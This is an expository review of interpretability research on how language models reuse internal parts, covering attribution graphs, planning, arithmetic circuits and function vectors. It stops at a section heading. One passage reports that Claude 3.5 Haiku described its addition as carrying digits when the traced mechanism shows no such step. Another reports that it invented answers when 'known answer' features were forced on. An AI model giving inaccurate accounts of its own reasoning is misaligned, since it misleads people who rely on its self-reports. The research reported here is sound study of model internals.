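Low overlap can be as misleading as high overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found 75 circuits for a single copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and the circuits for rarer tokens were larger, so they looked specialised.

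However, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared across most frequency bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the model has several interchangeable routes and small differences in the data affect which ones the search keeps.

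To check that their method can detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models where separate ablations had shown that the two rules used different components, the method found differences in both the circuits and their functions.

Other tasks also show partial sharing. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies the heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words find different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly include a common group whose effect transfers between families of relations. In *Weight Patching*, restoring 2,000 neurons found for one instruction-following task usually helps that task most but also helps others somewhat.

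Desai and Pendharkar's swaps between low-overlap circuits succeeded or failed depending on whether the steps matched. However, a finer measure of how similarly two circuits move through a cycle had almost no correlation with how well a swap worked (0.03).

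## General and task-specific features in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show what each unit represents and which other units it affects, for one prompt at a time. A list of shared units shows neither. The graph's nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, and its edges are the direct effects of these features on each other and on the output. Researchers can therefore examine a mechanism feature by feature and ask which parts the model would also use for other tasks.

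### Building the graph

The first step is to train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. A transcoder is a separate network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer l is

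ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

where a_1 lists the activations of the features in layer 1, and the matrix D_(1→l) converts them into their contribution at layer l. Training penalises both errors in the prediction and the amount of feature activity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

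To draw a graph for a particular prompt, researchers then do the following:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.
2. Replace the MLP neurons with the transcoder's features.
3. Add an error node wherever the predicted MLP output differs from the real one. With these corrections, the substitute's output on this prompt exactly matches the model's.
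4. Calculate the edges that connect the input tokens, features, error nodes and output logits.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is its weight to the target. Fixing the attention patterns makes everything between two features linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so its edge is 2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1, and "say Austin" has a threshold of 2.5, the two edges together activate it but neither could do so alone.

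Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand into supernodes. Because the graph describes the substitute model rather than the original, they check it by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph.

### Two steps and a shortcut

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin".

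Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the later steps also worked with a different state. Those steps needed stronger activations when the replacement wasn't a US state, which suggests that they don't work equally well for every kind of place.

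The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step path through "Texas" is only part of the mechanism.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested how reliable such swaps are by trying every ordered pair of the 50 states in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They weakened the features for one state, its capital and one of its cities, and strengthened the corresponding features for a second state. The model's answer changed to the second state's capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. The same method worked on 77.8% of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

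These figures are based on the best result for each pair across several combinations of features and strengths. When Birardi and Paulo used all the features at one fixed strength, the success rate for states was only 31.4%, compared with 4.6% for random features. This is still good evidence that the intermediate steps can be replaced, but replacing them often requires adjusting the choice of features or their strength.

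### One operation in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The mechanism combines an operation (find the opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. Features for the operation and the word respond to many languages, while other features track the language of the prompt and select the right word for "large".

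The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. The count of twenty probably overstates reuse, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer much. Since a feature is left out if its influence falls just below the cut-off on one prompt, the count of ten is probably too low. The model therefore probably uses between 37% and 74% of the 27 features in all three languages. These percentages are not estimates for the whole graph, because the researchers had already judged these features to be multilingual.

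Better evidence comes from changing each ingredient separately:

- Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in the appropriate language each time.
- Replacing the features for the size of "small" with features for the temperature of "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

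The parts therefore kept their roles in combinations different from the ones where the researchers found them. However, the first swap required activating the synonym features at six times their normal level. The sharing across languages is also uneven, because the multilingual "say large" features often affect English output words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

### A general path and a specific path

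Several mechanisms can contribute to the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues traced how an 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where it gives "basketball" a 65% probability. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Inhibiting the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Haiku.

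Suppose the general path adds 3 to the logit of every sport, while the Jordan path adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football". "Basketball" then beats "football" by 3, entirely because of the Jordan path. The general path makes both sports much more likely than an answer such as "Chicago". A catalogue of general parts would therefore explain why the answer is a sport, but we would need information about Jordan to explain why it is basketball.

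Another general mechanism determines whether Haiku answers a question. In conversations with a user, "can't answer" features are active by default. Haiku replies that it doesn't know when asked about the sport of an unfamiliar person, Michael Batkin. On the question about Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport seemingly at random. It also invented an answer when they activated these features on a request for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers.

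Features identified on a question about sport had the expected effect on a question about academic papers. This is strong evidence that they are general, although the description is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the successful interventions required unusually high activations.

### Planning a rhyme

Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

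The "green" feature came from a different poem and also responds to the word "green" in various contexts. Planning therefore seems to use an ordinary word feature in an unusual place, rather than a feature reserved for rhymes. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some planned words.

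#### Planning in smaller and larger models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused it to write that word and influenced the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" next if it is going to write "accountant", but "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper".

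The 14-billion-parameter model used "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always used "a", and the models of intermediate size scored in between. The model's "accountant" features represented the word in general, not only as a planned output. They activated "say a/an" features, which then promoted the right article.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had these planning features too, but far fewer were active when the models made mistakes. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of the active features by five, the models did much better on the "an" prompts. In a similar task about "is" and "are", models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". These models had the right information but often didn't use it when choosing the earlier word.

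Rhyming couplets were harder, and the largest model completed a rhyme about 60% of the time. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. There was therefore little evidence that the model wrote the second line to fit the rhyme, although it could carry the rhyme over from the first line.

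Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning is "piecemeal". Successful cases share a motif in which features for a future word activate others that promote the words before it. But the models don't use one planning circuit for every task, and may learn to plan for a grammatical article without learning to plan for a rhyme. We couldn't tell which tasks a model plans for just from knowing the parts and the motif.

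### Sorting features by generality

The features in these cases range from very broad to very narrow:

| Scope | Examples | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A whole kind of text | "this is about numbers", "say a number" | The right type of answer |
| An operation | "opposite", "say a capital", "known answer" | A step that applies to many words or entities |
| One entity or word | "Texas", "Michael Jordan", "rabbit" | The particular case |
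| One entity in one context | "law and government in Texas" | A narrow version of the particular case |

Lindsey and colleagues call the broadest features "boring" because their roles are basic and obvious. In arithmetic, for example, many features represent only that the prompt involves numbers or that the answer should be a number. These features are necessary and make up much of the graph, but they don't explain why the model outputs one number rather than another. They resemble the general-purpose components that can make two tasks' circuits overlap even when the tasks don't share an algorithm.

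Diagrams usually leave these features out, so the diagrams look more complete than they are. In a public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a human annotator put 21 features into five groups. Birardi and Paulo report that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through these features. The rest involves other features or error nodes. Their automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, and these accounted for 53%.

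The small set was still almost as useful for changing the answer. The human groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 38 of the other 49 states, and the automatic groups did so for 40. A few features can therefore be enough to control an answer even if they leave most of the computation unexplained.

The narrowest features raise a different problem, because a feature with a fixed meaning can play different roles in different prompts. The feature for law and government in Texas is active on the Dallas prompt, where only the connection to Texas matters. On a question about Texan courts, its legal meaning might matter more. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to "digital" in different forms and contexts. When the model is writing an acronym, their only relevant property is that the word starts with D. A catalogue entry would have to list all of these properties, and the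 prompt determines which ones are relevant.

#### Which layers contain the shared features

Birardi and Paulo also compared the graphs of different entities within the same domain. For states, the Jaccard overlap between two graphs averaged 0.54 in early layers and 0.29 in late ones. If the graphs have equal numbers of features, they share about 70% of their early features and 45% of their late ones. For products and their founders, the equivalent shares are about 66% and 28%. Birardi and Paulo interpret the early features as reusable primitives and the late ones as specific to the entity.

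Lindsey and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared paragraphs with their translations. The shared features were mostly in the middle layers, while features in the early and late layers were specific to a language. This is probably because early features respond to individual words, and a sentence shares almost no words with its Chinese translation, whereas two English questions about state capitals share many. Overlap in early layers may therefore reflect similar wording rather than a shared procedure.

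### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, so the clean mechanisms they describe may not be typical. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), other researchers searched more widely for informative graphs by having a language model rate 1,000 graphs of short Wikipedia passages. They reviewed ten by hand and found two interesting. In one, about an Academy Award, the model being studied promoted several award categories in parallel, each through its own group of features.

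Grouping features by hand can make them seem more general than they are. Two graphs may both contain a box marked "say a capital" even if the features inside are different. Groups can also include features with other meanings. The Michael Jordan group, for example, includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

Feature splitting has the opposite effect. As a transcoder gets larger, it tends to divide a broad concept among narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The same mechanism could therefore appear as different features on two prompts, so Lindsey and colleagues describe the generality they measure as "only a lower bound". The antonym graphs might have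 shared more than ten features if the same model had been studied with a smaller transcoder.

The substitute may also work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also built useful graphs directly from MLP neurons, so it is an open question whether transcoder features are the model's own units.

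Finally, the choice of output affects which features appear. Most graphs trace back from the next token, so they can miss information that the model represents but doesn't output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced back from a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the graphs for toxicity reduced the toxicity score by 60% without changing the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the next-token graphs changed the token every time but hardly affected the score.

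### Why the model attends where it does

The original kind of attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it leaves out a large part of the computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" was copied from earlier in the text. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally", which is the main thing an explanation of induction has to cover.

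Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. If we write the vectors at the current position and an earlier one as sums of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i · W g_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the current and earlier positions, f_i and g_j are those features' directions, and W is a matrix computed from the head's weights. A large term means that its pair of features makes the head attend more to the earlier position.

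On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the current word "Mary" also matched a feature meaning "the previous word was Mary". This is the standard induction rule, but it operates alongside knowledge about relatives' names. A reader could use a catalogue entry for induction to predict the answer, but not how much it depends on that knowledge.

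The antonym case also involves at least two mechanisms in attention. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features that help direct attention, Haiku began to produce French synonyms for "small".

Kamath and colleagues used the same method to find a promising candidate for a primitive. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and another set does if it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in what these heads compare was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to play similar roles when Haiku checks whether 18 + 5 = 23. We can describe them as checking whether two things are consistent, without naming either task. But Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of consistency these heads can check, and their method doesn't automatically identify why a head ignored the other positions.

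### Known parts or new parts

The transcoder's features are fixed before anyone draws a graph, so a graph can't contain a feature created for that prompt alone, and some reuse is inevitable. But with 30 million features, some may be useful on only a few kinds of prompt. Finding catalogued features in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model uses general parts.

Successful swaps are much stronger evidence. When researchers moved features for a state, an operation, a language or a planned word to another prompt, the features had the expected effects. At least for the steps researchers have identified, the graphs mostly show known parts in new arrangements. Palit and colleagues similarly found that their graphs for a concept share a core of features across prompts but differ outside it. The task-specific parts often supply data, such as the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas,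 rather than a new procedure. The role of the unidentified parts is less clear, and they carry much of the influence even in graphs that seem easy to read.

Wiring patterns also recur. Lindsey and colleagues often saw one feature affect another both directly and through an intermediate feature, as "Dallas" affects "Austin". Biologists call this a coherent feedforward loop. Such loops should be common in any transformer, because a feature can affect any later layer both directly and through the layers in between. We can learn little about what the features compute from the loop alone.

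A general rule for how features combine would be more useful. Part of the weight between two features is the same on every prompt, so in principle these fixed weights could reveal such a rule. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest fixed weights connect features with no clear relationship, including some that are never active together. The connections made more sense once they accounted for how often features are active together, which they had to measure by running the model on many texts. The fixed weights also leave out connections that depend on attention. Someone with a complete catalogue of features could recognise many of those in a new graph, but would still need to run the model to find out which features it uses and how they connect.

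## One addition mechanism used in many settings

A language model needs addition for sums, tables, dates and code, so addition is a good test of how many tasks one known part can help explain. The model has to recognize that the text calls for a sum, work out which numbers to add, and add them. The first two steps are routing, like the work of the instruction decoder in the microprocessor.

### Adding 36 and 59

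Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". The graph contains two parallel paths:

- On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

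Together, the two results promote "95". Neither is enough alone, but numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so a rough sum that is off by less than 5 picks out the right one. Here the candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is closest to the rough sum of 92. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step because the rough sum already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, so it is called a lookup feature. If the order of the digits doesn't matter, a complete table for single digits would need only 55 entries.

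When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Anyone who used this reply to decide what to look for would have searched for a carrying step that the graph doesn't show.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Anthropic's researchers found that this lookup feature also activates on many texts that contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurement periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began at minute 6, so Haiku predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another is a table of costs in which $35,820 follows $26,880.

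A third setting is a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. *Polymer* was founded in 1960 and publishes a volume a year, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph contains five features that also appear in simple sums, along with two groups of features about journals. One group represents journals founded around 1960 and seems to supply the approximate path, while the other represents journals founded in years ending in 0 and seems to supply the last-digit path.

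The researchers then suppressed the lookup feature in the citation example. This had little direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through the features for the sum. When they replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the right change, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the other path still supplies the rest of the year.

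This is strong evidence that the feature keeps its role in a very different setting, although it comes from a single citation. The evidence from the two tables is weaker because it shows only that the feature was active.

### When the sum is not the answer

Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", which would be wrong here, but they also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features represent the type of expression and favour the second use.

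A catalogue entry reading "adds 4 and 5" would be correct but would leave out what happens to the sum. Routing therefore has to determine whether to add, which numbers to add, and where the result goes. The researchers noted that the model must determine the first two before the addition features can work, and that nobody had explained how it does so across such different texts.

### Months, weekdays and hours

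Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which it represents the months.

To show this, they searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the result of each task, then swapped only those directions between prompts. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer "14". The second kind of swap produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if we include answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but moving them into ordinary sums produced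 different numbers, so the model hadn't yet reduced them to a position in the year.

The model represents the sum n as an angle on several circles with different periods T:

θ_T(n) = 360° × n / T

For n = 14, the angle on the circle with period 10 is 504°, which is the same as 144°, the angle for 4, so this circle represents only the last digit. The angle on the circle with period 100 is 50.4°, which indicates the number's rough size. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit ordinary decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. This split between last digit and rough size resembles the one in Haiku, although the models and units of analysis differ.

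Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. All 16 neurons that met the same threshold for months, and all 15 for weekdays, were among these 28. This is much better evidence of reuse than an overlap between large circuits, because the shared part is small and its function is known.

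The swaps also show that the addition is separate from how the model uses its result. The rest of the prompt determined the form of the answer. The model still named a month when the result of an addition problem was moved into a question about months, and it still gave a number when a result from a months question was moved into an addition problem.

The model often goes wrong in that later step. When it answered a months question incorrectly, swapping the result into a sum still revealed the right total 63% of the time. For instance, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could reach 30 and then fail to convert 30 to June. The model also can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12 (dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder), even though it answers 82% of months questions correctly when the interval is at most a year. The conversion may therefore be specific to months, but Feucht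 and colleagues didn't investigate how it works.

### Moving activations between formats

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested a more direct repair on three Llama-3 models. It built on the view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. The researchers found problems that a model solved in one format, such as Python code, but failed as a plain sum. They then copied the activations of the neurons shared by all the formats from the successful run to the failed one.

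With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the failures. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the way shared neurons are activated, not from separate circuits for each format.

The result is less conclusive than the percentages suggest, because the copied activations may simply contain the right answer. They come from the second half of the network, on a problem with the same numbers. The experiment shows that later layers can use these neurons in either format, but not why the failed run went wrong. In a finer comparison, the neurons' roles also only partly matched across formats. Among the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% fell into exactly the same category of heuristic in all three formats, and fewer than 25% did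 for the other operations.

### Choosing the operation

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3 8B determines which operation a word problem requires. They generated 3,600 short problems from 1,200 templates. At the final token, information about the operation appears in layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also found addition in layer 18 of a closely related model.

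Cheng and colleagues tested this order by copying the final token's state from one problem to another. In their example, the first problem requires 5 + 3 and the second requires 11 − 7.

| Layer copied | What the copied state should contain | Answer that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Addition, but not the numbers | 18, from 11 + 7 |
| 18 | Addition and both numbers | 8, from 5 + 3 |

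They also used problems with letters instead of numbers. Copying the state from a story whose answer is x − y into a story that requires 5 + 3 changed the model's preferred answer from 8 to 2. The effect was almost the same when the two stories had unrelated wording, and the method also worked for multiplication and division. This is the best evidence that part of the routing is general. The model appears to have a reusable signal for "subtract" that later layers can apply to the numbers in the current problem.

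Writing out their reasoning also helps models carry out an operation much more than it helps them choose one. On a set of school maths problems, it improved four models' calculation of a given expression by an average of 58.7 percentage points, but their ability to find the right expression, with letters in place of numbers, by only 6.7 points.

### Getting the numbers to the adder

A model also has to bring the right numbers together. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between tokens that Llama-3-8B needs to add. They replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with its average over prompts that had the same wording and the same token in that position, but different numbers elsewhere. Each number's position so kept its own value but had no information about the other number. They then let the final token read from the other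 positions only in layers 15 and 16.

They measured how many of the full model's correct answers this reduced version could reproduce:

| Prompt | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|
| "A + B =" | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% |
| A story about two people's cookies | 0.5% |
| A short Python program | 0.1% |

For plain sums of the form A + B + C, five of the 64 heads in the two layers were enough for 95.5% accuracy. Three of these heads each attended to a different number. Four of the five were also among the eight heads that the researchers kept for A + B − C.

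The failures on stories and programs show that the model needs more than this delivery system. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the missing components interpret the language or code. But the averages came from prompts with the same wording, so they probably preserved the information that the problem called for addition. The reduced version may instead have lacked earlier exchanges between tokens that depend on the particular numbers, such as those linking a number to the person who has that many cookies. The experiment doesn't show whether stories and programs need the same extra components.

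### Learning an extra step from examples

Sometimes a model has to infer from examples in the prompt what to do with a sum. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The model learned to answer 7, one more than the actual sum.

Their proposed mechanism resembles induction. In each example, early layers predict the ordinary sum, and previous-token heads detect that the given answer differs from it. At the final "=", six other heads attend to the earlier answers and output a signal to add one. When Ye and colleagues replaced these six heads' outputs with ones recorded on ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, but the model still added correctly, giving the ordinary sum every time.

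The heads divide this work unexpectedly. For example, one mainly promotes the ordinary answer plus one, while another promotes all larger digits. The same six heads also contribute when the model has to shift multiple-choice answers by one letter, shift letters in a cipher, or add in base 8.

In base 8, the model had an adder and a way to adjust the sum, but it usually failed to work out when the adjustment applied. For example, 25 + 16 is 43 in base 8, because 5 + 6 makes one eight and leaves 3. The model can reach this by finding the ordinary sum, 41, and adding 2. But 60 + 16 is 76 in both systems, so the model must also learn when to leave the sum alone. It correctly left the sum alone on 93 of 100 problems that needed no change. On two kinds of problem that did need a change, it made the right one on only 16 of 100 problems of the first kind and 14 of 100 of the second.

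### Is recognising addition a general skill?

If the model uses general parts to detect that a task needs addition, very different cues should produce the same internal signal. A story about someone buying apples and a column of rising costs would both activate "add", and a shared set of heads would then supply the numbers. The transfers between word problems support the later part of this account, but they don't show how the model gets from "buys" to addition, or whether a table activates the same signal as a story.

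For the *Polymer* citation, the model may have to take several steps before that signal. It has to recall the journal's founding year, treat the volume number as a count of years, and start counting from the year before the journal began. This procedure would work for many journals but not for finding the end of an astronomical measurement. A middle possibility is therefore that the model learns a separate way of recognising addition for each kind of text, and these all feed one adder.

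Work on number words also suggests that access to the adder is uneven. The models that de Varda and colleagues tested rarely solved a sum written in words unless the circuit for digits contributed. When a model fails, it could have an adder but not route the problem to it, or it could equally have failed to turn the words into numbers that the adder can use. The circuits are related in the other direction too. When the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, a circuit found from Italian problems could also predict success on problems in digits.

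If each kind of text needs its own recognition procedure, a catalogue would still save researchers from explaining addition again each time, but they would have to explain the procedures, which may be much larger than a group of 28 neurons. To help find out whether separate procedures are needed, researchers could copy the "subtract" signal from a story about cookies into the *Polymer* citation. If citations use the same signal as stories, the predicted year should move from 1995 towards 1923 (1959 − 36).

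## Function vectors: compact codes for which task to perform

When Cheng and colleagues moved a "subtract" signal from one word problem to another, they had to copy the model's whole state at the final token. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) isolated similar signals in a more compact form. A function vector is an activation vector that makes a model perform a given task when researchers add it to the hidden state (the contents of the residual stream at one layer and position). If models use vectors like these to select tasks, and the vectors combine in a regular way, they could supply part of the general rule that a catalogue of primitives needs.

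### Extracting the vector

Todd and colleagues started with prompts that give ten worked examples of a task, such as ten words with their opposites, followed by a new word. A model that answers correctly has inferred the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. They then looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the final token.
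2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and run the model again.
3. In the shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and average the results over many tasks.
5. Take the heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs for the task of interest. The total is that task's function vector.

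In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads, the function vector comes from ten heads. Patching the most influential head alone raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05. The same ten heads supply the vector for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks.

Todd and colleagues added the vector at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. On prompts with no examples, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole hidden state instead gave only 9.5%, so selecting the right heads matters a lot.

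The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J almost never produced the opposite of x, but with the vector for opposites it did so 67.7% of the time. With the vector for French translation, GPT-J wrote that the word "daily" means "tous les jours". It sometimes wrote the rest of the passage in French too, so a vector can encode more than the intended task.

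Two other things are called "task vectors". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found the first kind, which they describe in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Like function vectors, these are activations, but they come from the whole hidden state at an intermediate layer rather than from selected heads. Hendel and colleagues divide in-context learning into two stages, one that condenses the examples into a vector and one that applies the vector to the new input. Ilharco and colleagues use "task vector" to mean the change in a model's weights after extra training on a task. Adding this kind of vector changes the model itself, whereas adding a function vector affects only the run in which it is added.

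### Adding and subtracting tasks

Suppose a prompt lists Italy, Russia, China, Japan and France. A model could copy the first country (Italy), copy the last (France), name the capital of the first (Rome) or name the capital of the last (Paris). If each task's vector is the sum of a part for which item to use and a part for what to do with it, then

first-capital + last-copy − first-copy
= (first + capital) + (last + copy) − (first + copy)
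= last + capital

We could therefore calculate the vector for the fourth task without ever giving the model an example of it. Todd and colleagues tried this with eight operations on the last item of a list. The results for GPT-J were:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
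| Name a country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name a product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Form the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Form the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The calculated vector did better than the extracted one on every operation except translation, and on three operations it did better than prompting with ten examples. GPT-J could evidently name the capital of the last country more often than its performance with examples suggests, so it may have had trouble inferring the task from them.

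The failures have at least two causes. A single vector may not trigger the task reliably, or adding the parts may not work. The first is the main problem for plurals and past tenses, where GPT-J was about 90% accurate with examples but neither vector reached 30%. In Llama 2 70B, the calculated vector matched or beat the extracted one on all eight operations. On capitals, it scored 94%, compared with 91% for the extracted vector and 81% for ten examples. Translation still failed, with the two vectors scoring 17% and 13%, compared with 84% for examples. In Llama 2 13B, addition often failed. On capitals, the calculated vector scored 37%, about half the extracted vector's 73%.

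The results for Llama 2 70B are good evidence for a general rule, because someone with three of the vectors could have predicted the effect of the fourth. But the rule covers a narrow range of cases. All eight tasks select an item and then transform it, and the order of these steps makes no difference. Naming all five capitals and then choosing the last also gives Paris. In other tasks, order often matters. Adding 2 to 3 and then doubling gives 10, while doubling 3 and then adding 2 gives 8. The sum of an "add 2" vector and a "double" vector is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish these tasks, and the model would need some other way to represent the order.

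### Steps in a chain of reasoning

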